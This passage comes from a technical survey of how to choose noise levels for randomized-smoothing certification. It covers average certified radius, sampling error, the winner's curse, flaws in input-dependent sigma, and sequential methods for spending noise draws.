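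The evidence that this harms hard inputs is strong for CIFAR-10, but there are exceptions. On ImageNet at sigma = 1.00, CAT-RS has the highest ACR, ties with ordinary training at radius zero and beats it at every larger radius. Zhai and colleagues had also reported that MACER was more accurate than ordinary training at radius zero on CIFAR-10 (81% against 75% at sigma = 0.25). Sun and colleagues use a stronger version of ordinary training in their comparison, with four noisy copies of each image, which reaches 81.3%.

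Their own breakdown of the method also complicates the argument. At sigma = 0.50, discarding hard images and reweighting the rest raised ACR from 0.525 to 0.672 and accuracy at radius zero from 65.7% to 68.5%. Accuracy at radius zero fell below its starting point only when they added the adversarial noise. A higher ACR is therefore compatible with worse results on hard inputs, but doesn't prove that those results got worse.

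### Which inputs enter the average

Some papers average the radius only over correctly classified inputs. This rule nearly always favours more noise. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and certified CIFAR-10 networks at seven noise levels and calculated both averages:

| Noise level | Average over all inputs | Average over correct inputs | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% |
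| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 9.8% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5.4% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% |

The average over all inputs peaks at sigma = 0.50, although the difference from sigma = 1.00 is smaller than the variation between runs. The average over correct inputs keeps rising to the end of the table, because it excludes the images misclassified at high noise levels and the remaining images have large radii. Dividing the first average by the second gives the share of images classified correctly, which drops from about 82% at sigma = 0.12 to 18% at sigma = 3.00.

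Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the loss of whole classes to geometry. If one class occupies a small region surrounded by others, points near its edge get most of their votes from noisy samples that land outside it, so the region shrinks as sigma grows and can eventually disappear. An average over all inputs includes these errors but doesn't show whether they fall mostly on a few classes.

A median radius can also reflect the number of draws more than the model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that sort network traffic into types of attack, using only 200 draws per input. The median radii range from about 0.45 to 0.96 for noise levels between 0.25 and 1.00. With 200 draws, no radius at sigma = 0.25 can exceed 0.456, so a median of 0.45 there means that all 200 draws agreed on at least half the inputs. The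 best noise level also depended on the score. For LLaMA3 on one dataset, the median radius was highest at sigma = 1.00, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was highest at sigma = 0.50.

### The distribution of p

Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p itself as a curve. For each threshold t between 0.5 and 1, the curve gives the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with p of at least t. The true curve doesn't depend on the budget or on alpha, and anyone can use it to compute certified accuracy for any budget.

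The share of inputs that a short run will certify is roughly the share whose p is above the smallest value that would usually be enough to certify the target radius. In the paper's example, the target radius is 0.5 at sigma = 1.00, and with 100 draws and an alpha of 0.01 the required p is 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of images are above that, so a run with 100 draws should certify about that share of all images. The full run certified 36.5%. The prediction is an average, since images close to the threshold may pass in one run and fail in the next.

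A developer can also apply the conversion in reverse to published results, without running the network. At sigma = 0.50, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 with 100,000 draws. An image needs p of about 0.979 for that, so roughly 37% of the images have at least this p. With 1,000 draws, the same p gives a radius of about 0.88, so a screening run should certify about 37% of images at that radius.

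An estimated curve depends on the sampling budget, because a unanimous vote in a small run doesn't show exactly how close p is to 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend 100,000 draws and leave corrections for smaller budgets to later work. This makes the curve more suitable for reporting a full run than for screening with a small one.

Comparing the curves doesn't always produce a winner, because many pairs cross. At sigma = 0.50, Sun and colleagues' method has the highest ACR but performs worst at thresholds below 0.75. To compare different noise levels, a developer must also convert each p into a radius and then decide which radii matter.

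### Re-scoring stored counts

A developer who isn't sure which score to use can postpone part of the decision, because the target radius doesn't affect the noise draws or the calculation of each certified radius. If the program saves the vote count, the candidate class and the correct label for each input at each noise level, the developer can later compute certified accuracy at any radius, either kind of average, the median and the estimated distribution of p. For five noise levels and 500 images, this takes 2,500 short records.

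A developer who saves only the share of images certified at one target radius must repeat the whole screening run if the target later moves, for example from 0.5 to 0.75. Storing the vote counts for each image avoids this, but counts from one sigma cannot replace draws at another, because different noise produces different votes. Stored counts also make it easy to try many scores and keep the one that favours a preferred setting, so the developer should fix the selection rule before looking at the results.

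### The case for keeping the average radius

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Sun and colleagues. The best argument for ACR is still the one Zhai and colleagues gave when they introduced it. Certified accuracy ranks one model above another only if it is better at every radius, which is rare, so a comparison needs a single number. ACR is also useful in screening because it doesn't drop to zero when the budget is too small to certify a particular radius.

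The objections also matter less for tuning than for research on training methods, because a researcher can design a training method around ACR, as Sun and colleagues did deliberately, whereas a developer choosing among five noise levels for an existing network has much less room to exploit the score. However, ACR gives an extra 0.1 of radius the same weight everywhere, and few applications need protection at every radius up to the ceiling.

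Limiting the range of radii solves part of this problem. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) selects a single sigma using the sum of certified accuracies over a list of radii, which approximates ACR over the range the list covers. The selected sigma can depend on that range. For the networks in the first table, summing over radii from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.25 selects sigma = 0.25. Extending the list to 2.5 selects 0.50, and ACR, which covers every radius, selects 1.00.

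A simple version caps every radius at the largest useful value before averaging. With a cap of 1.0, the same three networks score 0.56, about 0.49 and about 0.37, which reverses their order by ordinary ACR. A cap also stops extra draws from adding radius that nobody needs. In the two-class example, the constant classifier would score 0.5 at all three budgets, and the 90% classifier would score higher at every budget. A capped average still does not show which inputs fail, so a developer who uses one should also check accuracy at radius zero and on the worst class.

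## Chance error and the effect of picking the winner

When Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, sigma = 0.25 scored 49% and sigma = 0.50 scored 46%. A different 500 images could have reversed that order. The winning score also tends to be too high, because a setting that comes first in a close comparison has usually benefited from chance.

### Error from inputs and error from draws

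The developer certifies only a sample of inputs, and another sample might have been easier or harder. For each input the program makes a random set of noise draws, and another set would have given a slightly different radius. If the developer certifies m inputs with n draws each, the variance of the average certified radius is approximately

variance = (A + B/n) / m

A is the variance between inputs if draws were unlimited, and B/n is the variance that the draws add to a typical input's radius. Using more inputs reduces both terms, but using more draws reduces only the second.

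For CIFAR-10 at sigma = 0.50, the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues published imply a standard deviation of about 0.55 between images, so A is about 0.31. B depends on the top-class probability p:

B = σ² · p(1 − p) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))²

where φ is the normal density. At p = 0.9 this gives 0.73. With 500 images, the standard error of the average radius is then 0.0250 at 100 draws, 0.0248 at 1,000 and 0.0247 at 100,000. A thousand times as many draws reduces the error by about 1%. B is larger for inputs with p closer to 1, but even at p = 0.99 the draws add only about 1% to the variance once there are 1,000 of them.

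Each input either passes or fails certification, so the variance of certified accuracy is Q(1 − Q)/m for any number of draws, where Q is the average chance of passing and m is the number of inputs. If Q is 49% and there are 500 inputs, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points whether the program makes 100 draws per input or 100,000. Extra draws turn inputs with an even chance of passing into near-certain passes or failures. Less of the error then comes from the draws and more from which inputs were sampled, but the total doesn't fall. Extra draws do raise Q, because certificates shrink less.

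Cohen and colleagues provide a correction for a whole test set, which lowers 49% to about 48%. It accounts only for false certificates caused by unlucky noise draws and treats the 500 images as fixed. A 95% confidence interval that accounts for the choice of images runs from about 45% to 53%.

### Dividing a fixed number of model calls

Certifying 500 inputs with 1,000 draws each takes 550,000 model calls, including the 100 draws per input that CERTIFY uses to guess the class. The table shows other ways to use the same number of calls on one setting, assuming a certified accuracy of 49% throughout and the CIFAR-10 values of A and B from above.

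| Draws per input | Inputs | Error in certified accuracy (points) | Error in average radius | Radius ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,750 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 1.50 sigma |
| 300 | 1,375 | 1.3 | 0.015 | 2.00 sigma |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.2 | 0.025 | 2.46 sigma |
| 10,000 | 54 | 6.8 | 0.075 | 3.20 sigma |

For the average radius, the number of draws that minimises chance error is

n = √(100 · B / A)

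which is about 15 here. The 100 under the root is the cost of guessing the class, and without that cost a single draw per input would be best. But 15 draws can't certify a radius above 0.33 sigma, so chance error is the wrong basis for choosing n. A better approach is to set n high enough for the target radius and for a fair comparison between noise levels, then spend all remaining calls on more inputs until the labelled inputs run out.

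Sometimes the total number of calls is too small to compare noise levels reliably. Comparing sigma = 0.25 with sigma = 0.50 at a radius of 0.75 takes at least 5,114 draws per input, and a fair comparison takes several times that. At 10,000 draws per image, 550,000 calls cover only 54 images, and the resulting chance error of 6.8 percentage points would hide most differences between neighbouring noise levels.

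### Comparing settings on the same inputs

If two settings are each tested on a different sample of 500 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3-point gap on ImageNet. Certifying the same images with both settings reduces this error, because a hard sample then lowers both scores. The totals in this table match the ImageNet percentages, but the four inner counts are hypothetical.

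| | Certified at sigma 0.50 | Not certified at sigma 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at sigma 0.25 | 210 | 35 | 245 |
| Not certified at sigma 0.25 | 20 | 235 | 255 |
| Total | 230 | 270 | 500 |

The two settings agree on 445 images, which reveal nothing about which setting is better. Only the other 55 matter. Let b = 35 be the images that only sigma = 0.25 certifies and c = 20 those that only sigma = 0.50 certifies. Then

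difference = (b − c) / m = 3 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m = 1.5 points

Separate samples would need about 2,300 images per setting to reach the same precision.

McNemar's test, the standard test for such a table, gives about a 6% chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 if each of the 55 images were equally likely to favour either setting. With separate samples, two equally good settings would differ by three points or more about 34% of the time. Pairing therefore makes the evidence for sigma = 0.25 much stronger, though still not conclusive. Pairing helps more when the settings agree more often, so the gain is usually larger for neighbouring noise levels than for distant ones.

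To compare two settings by average certified radius, the developer subtracts one setting's radius from the other's for each image and calculates the standard error of the mean difference. This pairing removes much of the variance between images, so the random noise draws account for a larger share of what remains. If the radii at two noise levels have a correlation of 0.9, using only 100 draws per image adds about 24% to the variance of the difference, compared with 2% to the variance of one setting's average. Using 1,000 draws adds about 2% to the variance of the difference.

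The program can reduce this remaining error by multiplying the same standard normal noise by each sigma, so that chance tends to affect all the vote counts in the same direction. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* uses the same rescaling to get steadier gradients when it optimises sigma. Each certificate remains valid on its own because its draws have the right distribution.

### The winner's curse

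Suppose ten settings all have a true certified accuracy of 49%, and a developer measures each on a separate set of 500 images. The scores scatter around 49% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the developer picks the highest. On average that score is 52.4%, or 3.4 points too high, because choosing the maximum selects for favourable errors. Statisticians call this selection bias or the winner's curse. In machine learning it is a form of overfitting in model selection, where the choice of setting partly reflects quirks of the inputs used for tuning.

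The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Using the same inputs for every setting reduces it, because an error that all the settings share can't affect which one wins. The last column assumes that every pair of settings has errors as strongly correlated as those in the hypothetical table of counts.

| Equally good settings | Average excess in standard errors | Separate inputs (points) | Same inputs (points) |
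|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

Real settings are rarely equal, and a clear leader needs less luck to win. For two settings whose true scores differ by d, with a standard error of s for the measured difference, the winner's score is too high on average by

bias = s · φ(d/s)

When the true gap between two settings is three points and each is tested on separate inputs, the bias is 0.8 points and the worse setting is picked 17% of the time. Testing both on the same inputs cuts the bias to below 0.1 points and the chance of picking the worse setting to about 2%.

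### Validity after selection

The full run's certificates stay valid however the developer chose the setting. For any fixed sigma, the chance that a certificate from new draws is false is at most alpha. The new draws are independent of the screening run, so this limit applies whichever sigma won:

P(false) = Σ P(sigma j wins) · P(false at sigma j) ≤ alpha

The developer could even have screened on the same inputs or guessed sigma. The argument does require the number of draws to be fixed in advance. Stopping as soon as the votes look good enough requires confidence sequences, which the next section covers.

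New noise draws in the full run remove the part of the winning setting's luck that came from the old draws, but not the part that came from the images. If the 500 screening images happened to suit sigma = 0.25 unusually well, they will still suit it in the full run. The resulting certified accuracy is correct for those 500 images but too high, on average, as an estimate for new ones.

The remedy is to divide the labelled inputs into two groups before screening. The developer compares settings on the first group, the validation set, and does the full run on the second, the test set. This takes no extra model calls, because the number of calls depends on how many inputs each run uses, not which ones. The validation images must also be new to the network, since votes on its training images are likely to be more one-sided than those on unseen images.

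For their summary table, Cohen and colleagues chose the best sigma for each radius using the same 500 ImageNet images on which they reported accuracy. The resulting bias is probably well under one point, because they compared only three noise levels and the best two were at least three points apart at every radius. The bias can be larger when a search covers more settings. Scholten and colleagues compared 1,000 combinations of noise parameters on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If all the combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about five points too high. The true figure is smaller because the combinations were tested on the same images and differ in quality, but a search of that size should have separate test images.

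### Choosing sigma for each input

So far the same sigma has applied to every input. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* argues that this wastes robustness, because an input far from any class boundary could tolerate more noise and have a larger certified radius, while that much noise could make the model misclassify an input close to a boundary.

Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, make the search for each input's best sigma cheap. They found that as sigma increases, the certified radius usually rises to a single peak and then falls, a shape called quasiconcave. This held for 97% to 98% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested and 90% to 93% of the ImageNet images. With a single peak, a program can search by halving:

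1. Start with the range from 0.12 to 0.50 and take the midpoint.
2. Estimate the radius slightly above and slightly below the midpoint.
3. Keep the half in which the radius is rising towards the peak.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.
5. Compare the resulting sigma with the original one and keep whichever gives the larger radius.

Six rounds locate the peak to within 0.006 and take about 6,000 extra draws, or 6% of a standard run. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius rose from 0.270 to 0.400 for the network trained at sigma = 0.12 and from 0.538 to 0.658 for the one trained at 0.50. A grid of 24 noise levels took more than 20 times as long and scored slightly lower, at 0.378 and 0.633. Kung and Chen attribute the lower scores to the grid's limited range and precision. But they ran the grid on only 200 images, which gives the average radius a standard error of about 0.04, so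 chance may also have contributed to the gap unless both methods used the same images.

If the program compares k certificates for an input and reports the largest, the failure probability can reach k · alpha. The same applies when a developer picks the best of five settings without a full run. With 24 noise levels and an alpha of 0.001, the failure probability can reach 2.4%. Using alpha/k for each certificate keeps it to at most alpha, but for 24 levels at 100,000 draws this lowers the radius ceiling from 3.81 to 3.72 sigma. Keeping the old ceiling would take 46% more draws.

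A developer can avoid correcting for the selection by using the search only to pick sigma and then certifying with new draws. Kung and Chen's search ends by comparing two radii, so reporting the larger one directly would require computing each at alpha/2. Their published algorithm returns only sigma, however, so a developer can run a new certification at the full alpha.

### Why the ordinary certificate fails

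The main problem with choosing sigma for each input is that an attacker who alters the input may also change the sigma the system picks, and the certificate does not cover the classifier smoothed at that new sigma. Neither dividing alpha by k nor taking new draws solves this problem.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) give a simple counterexample in their work on input-dependent smoothing. Their classifier labels points in the plane as class 1 within a distance of 1 from the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing with sigma, because even strong noise rarely lands in the small circle. At sigma = 20, the formula gives a radius of about 77 for class 0, which includes the origin, only 50 away. But a search that starts at sigma = 0.25 at the origin will choose a small sigma there, and the smoothed classifier will return class 1. The certificate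 at (50, 0) is therefore false, even if every probability is known exactly.

The problem is worse for images because they have so many pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the length of a noise vector is close to 55 sigma and typically varies by only about 1.3%. If two sigmas differ by 5%, their noise distributions around the same image hardly overlap. The worst-case base classifier can therefore assign one class to the shorter noise vectors and another to the longer ones, so that changing sigma changes the smoothed classifier's prediction for the same image.

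Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the two sigmas must be for any certificate based on the vote share alone to be possible. At p = 0.99, when the altered input has the lower sigma, that sigma must be at least 92.4% of the original input's sigma for MNIST (a collection of small handwritten digits), 96.1% for CIFAR-10 and 99.5% for ImageNet. These minimums apply to an attacker who hardly moves the input. Certifying a useful distance requires the sigmas to be even closer.

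### Proposed repairs and their limits

One repair is to let sigma vary so slowly that it is nearly constant within the certified radius. Súkeník and colleagues set sigma according to the average distance from an input to its 20 nearest training images. In most of their experiments, moving an input by a distance of 1 could change sigma by at most 1% or 2%. They derived a valid radius by assuming the worst change this rule allows. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method beat constant noise at sigma = 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.50. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. They also proved that for a given input, sigma and p, the radius can never exceed the ordinary formula's, so any gain has to come from assigning better sigmas.

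A later version of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* keeps the ball around each certified input in memory and gives the same class to any later input inside it. It also shrinks new balls so that they don't overlap the old ones. Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which an attacker could exploit, and that two devices with different memories can issue contradictory certificates.

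Their strongest objection is that the guarantee now comes from the reserved balls instead of the votes. CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that a system could assign every one of them a radius of 4 or 5, probably without any overlap. By that standard it would beat every published method, although the radii would contain no information about the model. Large average radii from a memory-based method are therefore weak evidence of robustness. Kung and Chen acknowledge that deployment may require a constant sigma, and suggest the same memory as a solution, which is open to the same objections.

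*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) generates a separate noise pattern for each image, with different strengths for different pixels. Its proof assumes that the pattern chosen for the clean image stays the same when an attacker alters the image. The mathematics is sound under that assumption, but a deployed system receives only the altered image and can't determine which pattern the clean one had. The paper's prediction algorithm instead generates the pattern from whatever image it receives, so the certificate does not apply to the deployed system. The paper also includes patterns that are the same for every image, which avoid this problem.

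In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues certify the choice of sigma. A first smoothed model with one fixed noise level selects sigma from a short list by majority vote. CERTIFY then gives a radius within which this selection can't change. A second model classifies the image at the selected sigma and gets its own radius. Inside the smaller of the two radii, every altered image gets the same sigma, so the ordinary theorem applies. Each step has a failure probability of alpha/2, so the chance that either fails is at most alpha. With alpha halved, a unanimous vote needs only 10% more draws to support the same radius.

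This repair needs no memory and allows sigma to differ greatly between distant images. At radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 16% to 20% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods, and the method also worked on ImageNet. It adds about 60% overhead at inference. If the first model's vote on an image is close, the image gets a small radius even when the second model is almost unanimous.

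The first model's training labels also come from a small search. For each training image, Sun and colleagues certify every sigma on the list with only 100 draws and use the winner as the label. With so few draws, the largest sigma with a unanimous vote tends to win, but they report that using so few barely reduced the finished system's performance. Wrong labels can make the selected sigma less suitable, but they can't invalidate a certificate, because the final run certifies both the selection and the classification.

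## Methods that spend noise draws unevenly

The two-stage procedure gives every input the same number of draws, although many inputs need far fewer. Suppose the target radius requires a top-class probability p of at least 0.84. For an image with p = 0.5, the first 100 draws nearly always show that it will fail, and the other 99,900 draws of a full run do not change the result. Voráček gives a similar example, in which 1,000 draws are enough to tell p = 0.5 from p = 0.4 with about a two-in-a-billion chance of error. A program could stop early on such images and save its draws for the close cases. It could also drop clearly poor noise settings early.

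### Why an ordinary test can't stop early

The obvious shortcut is to recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every draw and stop as soon as it is high enough. This breaks the guarantee. Take an image on which two classes each have a true probability of exactly one half, so that any positive radius is false. At an alpha of 0.001, ten unanimous votes put the bound just above one half. The chance of that is 0.098%, which is within the limit. But a developer who keeps drawing after a failed test gets more chances:

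| Draws | Votes needed | Chance of first passing here | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| 14 | 13 | 0.061% | 0.159% |
| 18 | 16 | 0.032% | 0.191% |
| 21 | 18 | 0.033% | 0.224% |

Each row would be a valid test on its own, but together they allow more than twice the permitted rate of false certificates after 21 draws. If the developer never stops checking, this image is certain to get a false certificate eventually.

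The same problem affects a full run that narrowly misses its target. As Voráček points out, the first 100,000 draws have used up the whole alpha, so the developer can't add another 50,000 and test again.

### A separate budget for each input

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of draws from a small pilot sample. The developer sets a maximum budget, such as 100,000 draws, and a tolerated loss of radius, such as 0.05. For each input, the program then does the following:

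1. Make 1,000 pilot draws and compute a two-sided confidence interval for p.
2. For each end of the interval, look up the smallest budget whose radius is within 0.05 of the radius from 100,000 draws at the same vote share.
3. Take the larger of the two budgets and make the remaining draws.
4. Compute the lower bound and the radius as usual.

The lookup table doesn't depend on the model or the images, so the program computes it once, in under a second.

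This method uses the most noise draws on images with nearly unanimous votes, because their radii keep growing with extra draws. At sigma = 1.00, the exact bound implies about 82,000 draws for an image with a unanimous pilot vote and about 7,000 for one with 900 votes out of 1,000.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − alpha, the chosen budget keeps the loss of radius within the limit, and no smaller budget would do so for every p in the interval. This loss is the difference in radius between two budgets at the same vote share, so chance variation in the actual votes can make the loss larger or smaller.

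Spending draws unevenly cut the time to certify 500 ImageNet images at sigma = 1.00 from 962 minutes to 250, with an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.958. Giving every image the same 26,000 draws took equally long but gave an ACR of 0.917, and it reduced some radii by 0.35.

Allocating noise draws unevenly lowers certified accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at sigma = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49.4%, compared with 52.0% when the same total number of draws was allocated evenly. A loss of 0.05 in radius matters more at this noise level because it is 0.2 sigma.

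The published algorithm also has a flaw. It reuses the pilot votes in the final bound, although those votes helped set the number of draws. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that this number is fixed in advance, so the true failure rate could exceed alpha. Leaving the pilot votes out of the final count fixes this but requires 1,000 extra draws per image, about 4% of the average ImageNet budget at sigma = 1.00.

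A second version of the method may be more useful for comparing noise settings because it limits the loss to a fixed share of each radius, such as 5%. If every setting keeps between 95% and 100% of its ACR, a setting that leads by more than about 5% can't fall behind. Chen and colleagues needed about a third of the usual draws for this on ImageNet, so it is much slower than a screening run of 1,000 draws but much less likely to distort the ranking.

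### Staged certification at a preset radius

A developer who cares about one radius only needs to know whether each certificate reaches it, rather than the certificate's full size. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) use this to certify in stages in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. After the usual guess at the top class, each stage makes a fresh, much larger set of noise draws. The program certifies the image if the votes are clearly sufficient, gives up if clearly insufficient, and otherwise goes on to the next stage.

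Their example has a target radius of 0.25 at sigma = 0.25, which requires p of at least 0.841:

| Stage | New draws | Give up below | Certify from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 795 votes | 880 votes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8,270 votes | 8,538 votes |
| 3 | 125,000 | 105,607 votes | 105,607 votes |

An image with 900 votes in the first stage needs no more draws. One with 850 votes goes on to the second.

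With s stages, each test may fail with probability alpha/s, so the chance of a false certificate stays at or below alpha overall. A second parameter, beta, limits the chance of giving up too early on an image that deserves a certificate. The stricter tests would lower the radius ceiling, so the last stage has to be larger than a standard run of n draws by a factor of

1 + ln(s) / ln(1/alpha)

which is about 1.2 for four stages at an alpha of 0.001.

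The tests on CIFAR-10 at sigma = 0.25 used stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws. For a network with ordinary noisy training and a target radius of 0.25, this reduced the number of draws 20-fold from 100,000 per image. The first stage settled 75% of the images, and only 3% reached the last. With another training method, the reduction was 34-fold. At a target radius of 0.75, it was only five- to six-fold, because even a unanimous vote can't certify that radius before the third stage.

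The often-quoted 55-fold reduction applies to an ensemble of ten networks at the smaller target. Running time fell further, by a factor of 67, because the program skipped the other five networks for a noise draw whenever the first five agreed.

Staged certification gives a yes or no at one radius, so it can't produce an ACR, and each new target radius requires new tests. An image that reaches the last stage uses 131,100 draws, about 31% more than in a standard run.

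Those drawbacks are small when choosing sigma for a known target radius. Staged certification takes 17,000 to 19,000 draws per image at a radius of 0.75, which a 1,000-draw screen can't certify at sigma = 0.25. At 19,000 draws each, eight noise levels would take about 150,000 draws per image, or one and a half standard full runs instead of eight.

### Confidence sequences

Fixed stages still waste draws when the answer becomes clear between two of them. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval for p after every draw, with probability at least 1 − alpha that all the intervals contain p. The developer can therefore check after any draw and stop at any time. Voráček constructs such sequences in two ways.

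The first divides alpha among infinitely many tests. The program computes a new interval only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, and the test at 2^k draws gets

alpha_k = alpha / (k(k + 1))

These shares add up to alpha. The test at 65,536 draws gets 1/272 of alpha, which makes the estimation margin about 45% wider than in an ordinary test with the same number of draws. In his experiments, Voráček checked more often, whenever the number of draws had grown by 10%.

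The second method uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote, at odds that would be fair if that value were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1/alpha is at most alpha. If the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 at an alpha of 0.001, the program therefore rejects that value. After t votes, with x = 1 for the candidate class and 0 otherwise, the wealth is

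W_t(p) = product over all votes of (q/p)^x · ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(1 − x)

Here q is the gambler's estimate before each vote, equal to (H + 0.5)/(t' + 1) when the candidate class has won H of the t' earlier votes. The same bets work for every value of p, so the program needs only one set of votes and can find the ends of the interval by binary search.

For the evenly split image, rejecting p = 0.5 after a unanimous start takes 13 votes instead of 10, with the wealth reaching 1,270 at the thirteenth. The three extra votes are needed because the method allows a check after every draw.

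Voráček compared both methods with staged certification on CIFAR-10 at sigma = 1.00. The table gives the average number of draws needed to decide whether an image is certifiable at the target radius, for two training runs of the same network.

| Training run | Target radius | Staged | Betting | Divided alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1,976 | 531 | 635 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,557 |
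| First | 2.00 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 2,670 |
| Second | 0.50 | 4,150 | 2,206 | 2,665 |
| Second | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,665 | 1,674 |
| Second | 2.00 | 4,760 | 3,932 | 3,717 |

The confidence sequences needed fewer draws in every row, but the advantage of betting ranged from nearly fourfold to about 1.2-fold. Retraining the network changed the number of draws as much as the choice of method did, so a developer shouldn't expect a particular saving. All three methods took far fewer than 100,000 draws.

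Staged certification gives certificates as valid as Voráček's. He calls it a heuristic, which is fair as a description of how it divides draws and alpha.

A confidence sequence can also replace input-specific sampling, by stopping once the interval is narrow enough. Narrow intervals still take many draws, and reaching a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000 per image on average.

An image with p very close to the required value could keep the program running indefinitely, so a developer needs to cap the number of draws and count the image as uncertified if it reaches the cap. Images also finish at different times, which makes it harder to keep a graphics card busy. To address this, Voráček fills each batch with draws for whichever undecided images have had the fewest so far.

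Confidence sequences remain valid under repeated checks, but they don't correct for choosing among noise settings, so the chosen setting still needs new noise draws or a stricter alpha.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving is a general method for tuning machine-learning models. To save computation, it tests every setting on a small budget, discards the worse half, and repeats with a larger budget for the rest. The schedule below starts with eight noise levels and quadruples the draws in each round. Each round adds to the votes from earlier rounds, but the full run uses only new draws. The last column assumes a target radius of 0.75, and the counts exclude the draws used to guess the class.

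| Round | Noise levels | Draws per image at each level | New draws per image, all levels | Smallest sigma that can certify 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 0.23 |
| Full run | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.20 |

The total is 144,000 draws per image. Full runs for all eight levels would take 800,000, and screening all eight at 16,000 draws before one full run would take 228,000. A single screen at 1,000 draws would reduce the total to 108,000, but the choice of level would rest on much weaker evidence.

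Successive halving assumes that the best noise level ranks in the better half in every round. This is a weaker assumption than a single screen makes, because the best level doesn't have to rank first until the last round. For example, in Seferis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 averages, the two leading levels are in the wrong order at 25 draws but in the right order at 100, so halving with a second round at 100 draws would have corrected the error.

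Eliminating noise levels in rounds fails when the best level ranks near the bottom at first. Suppose the eight levels include sigma = 0.25 and the score is certified accuracy at radius 0.75. This level scores zero in the first round and is dropped, although it could certify that radius with 16,000 draws. A developer can prevent this by keeping every level until its budget is well above the smallest that can certify the target radius.

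Hyperband guards against a first round that is too small by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets. The runs range from many settings with few draws each to a few settings that all get the maximum. This works only if at least one run includes the best setting and starts with enough draws to show that it is best. The repetition multiplies the number of draws, so Hyperband makes little sense for eight noise levels, which a developer could test more thoroughly instead. It suits larger searches better, such as those over the four noise probabilities of a graph defence.

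### Racing over inputs

Racing methods compare noise levels on the same images and drop a level only when its confidence interval lies wholly below that of the best level so far. They are a form of best-arm identification, named after the search for the best of several slot machines. Each noise level is an arm, and each pull certifies one more image at that level.

A race can drop clearly worse noise levels after few images. In the full-run results for Sun and colleagues' method, sigma = 1.00 trails sigma = 0.25 by 23 percentage points at a radius of 0.5. If the two levels disagree on 30% of images, this gap reaches three standard errors after about 45 images. A three-point gap with disagreement on 11% of images takes about 1,100. These figures assume a single check, and a race that checks after every image needs somewhat more images, for the same reason that a certificate does. If two levels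 are nearly tied, the developer should stop the race and accept either, because the regret will be small.

Racing relies on a setting's expected score staying the same throughout the race. This holds if the race adds images and gives each the same number of draws, but not if it adds draws to a fixed set of images, because certificates and therefore scores grow with the number of draws. With too few draws per image, a race can eliminate the best setting with high statistical confidence. For a preset radius, the safest combination is to race over images and use staged certification or a confidence sequence for each image.

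None of the smoothing papers described so far uses successive halving, Hyperband or racing to choose noise parameters, so the savings given here are calculated rather than measured. Kung and Chen's search narrows the range of sigma in steps but doesn't raise the budget as candidates drop out.

### Predicting the votes

Another way to save draws is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict each class's share of the votes from the clean image. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained one using the recorded votes from 100,000 draws for each CIFAR-10 training image. For a new image, the program uses 100 real draws to check the top class. It then multiplies the predicted share by 100,000 and puts the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count. This takes about 20 milliseconds instead of 11.5 seconds.

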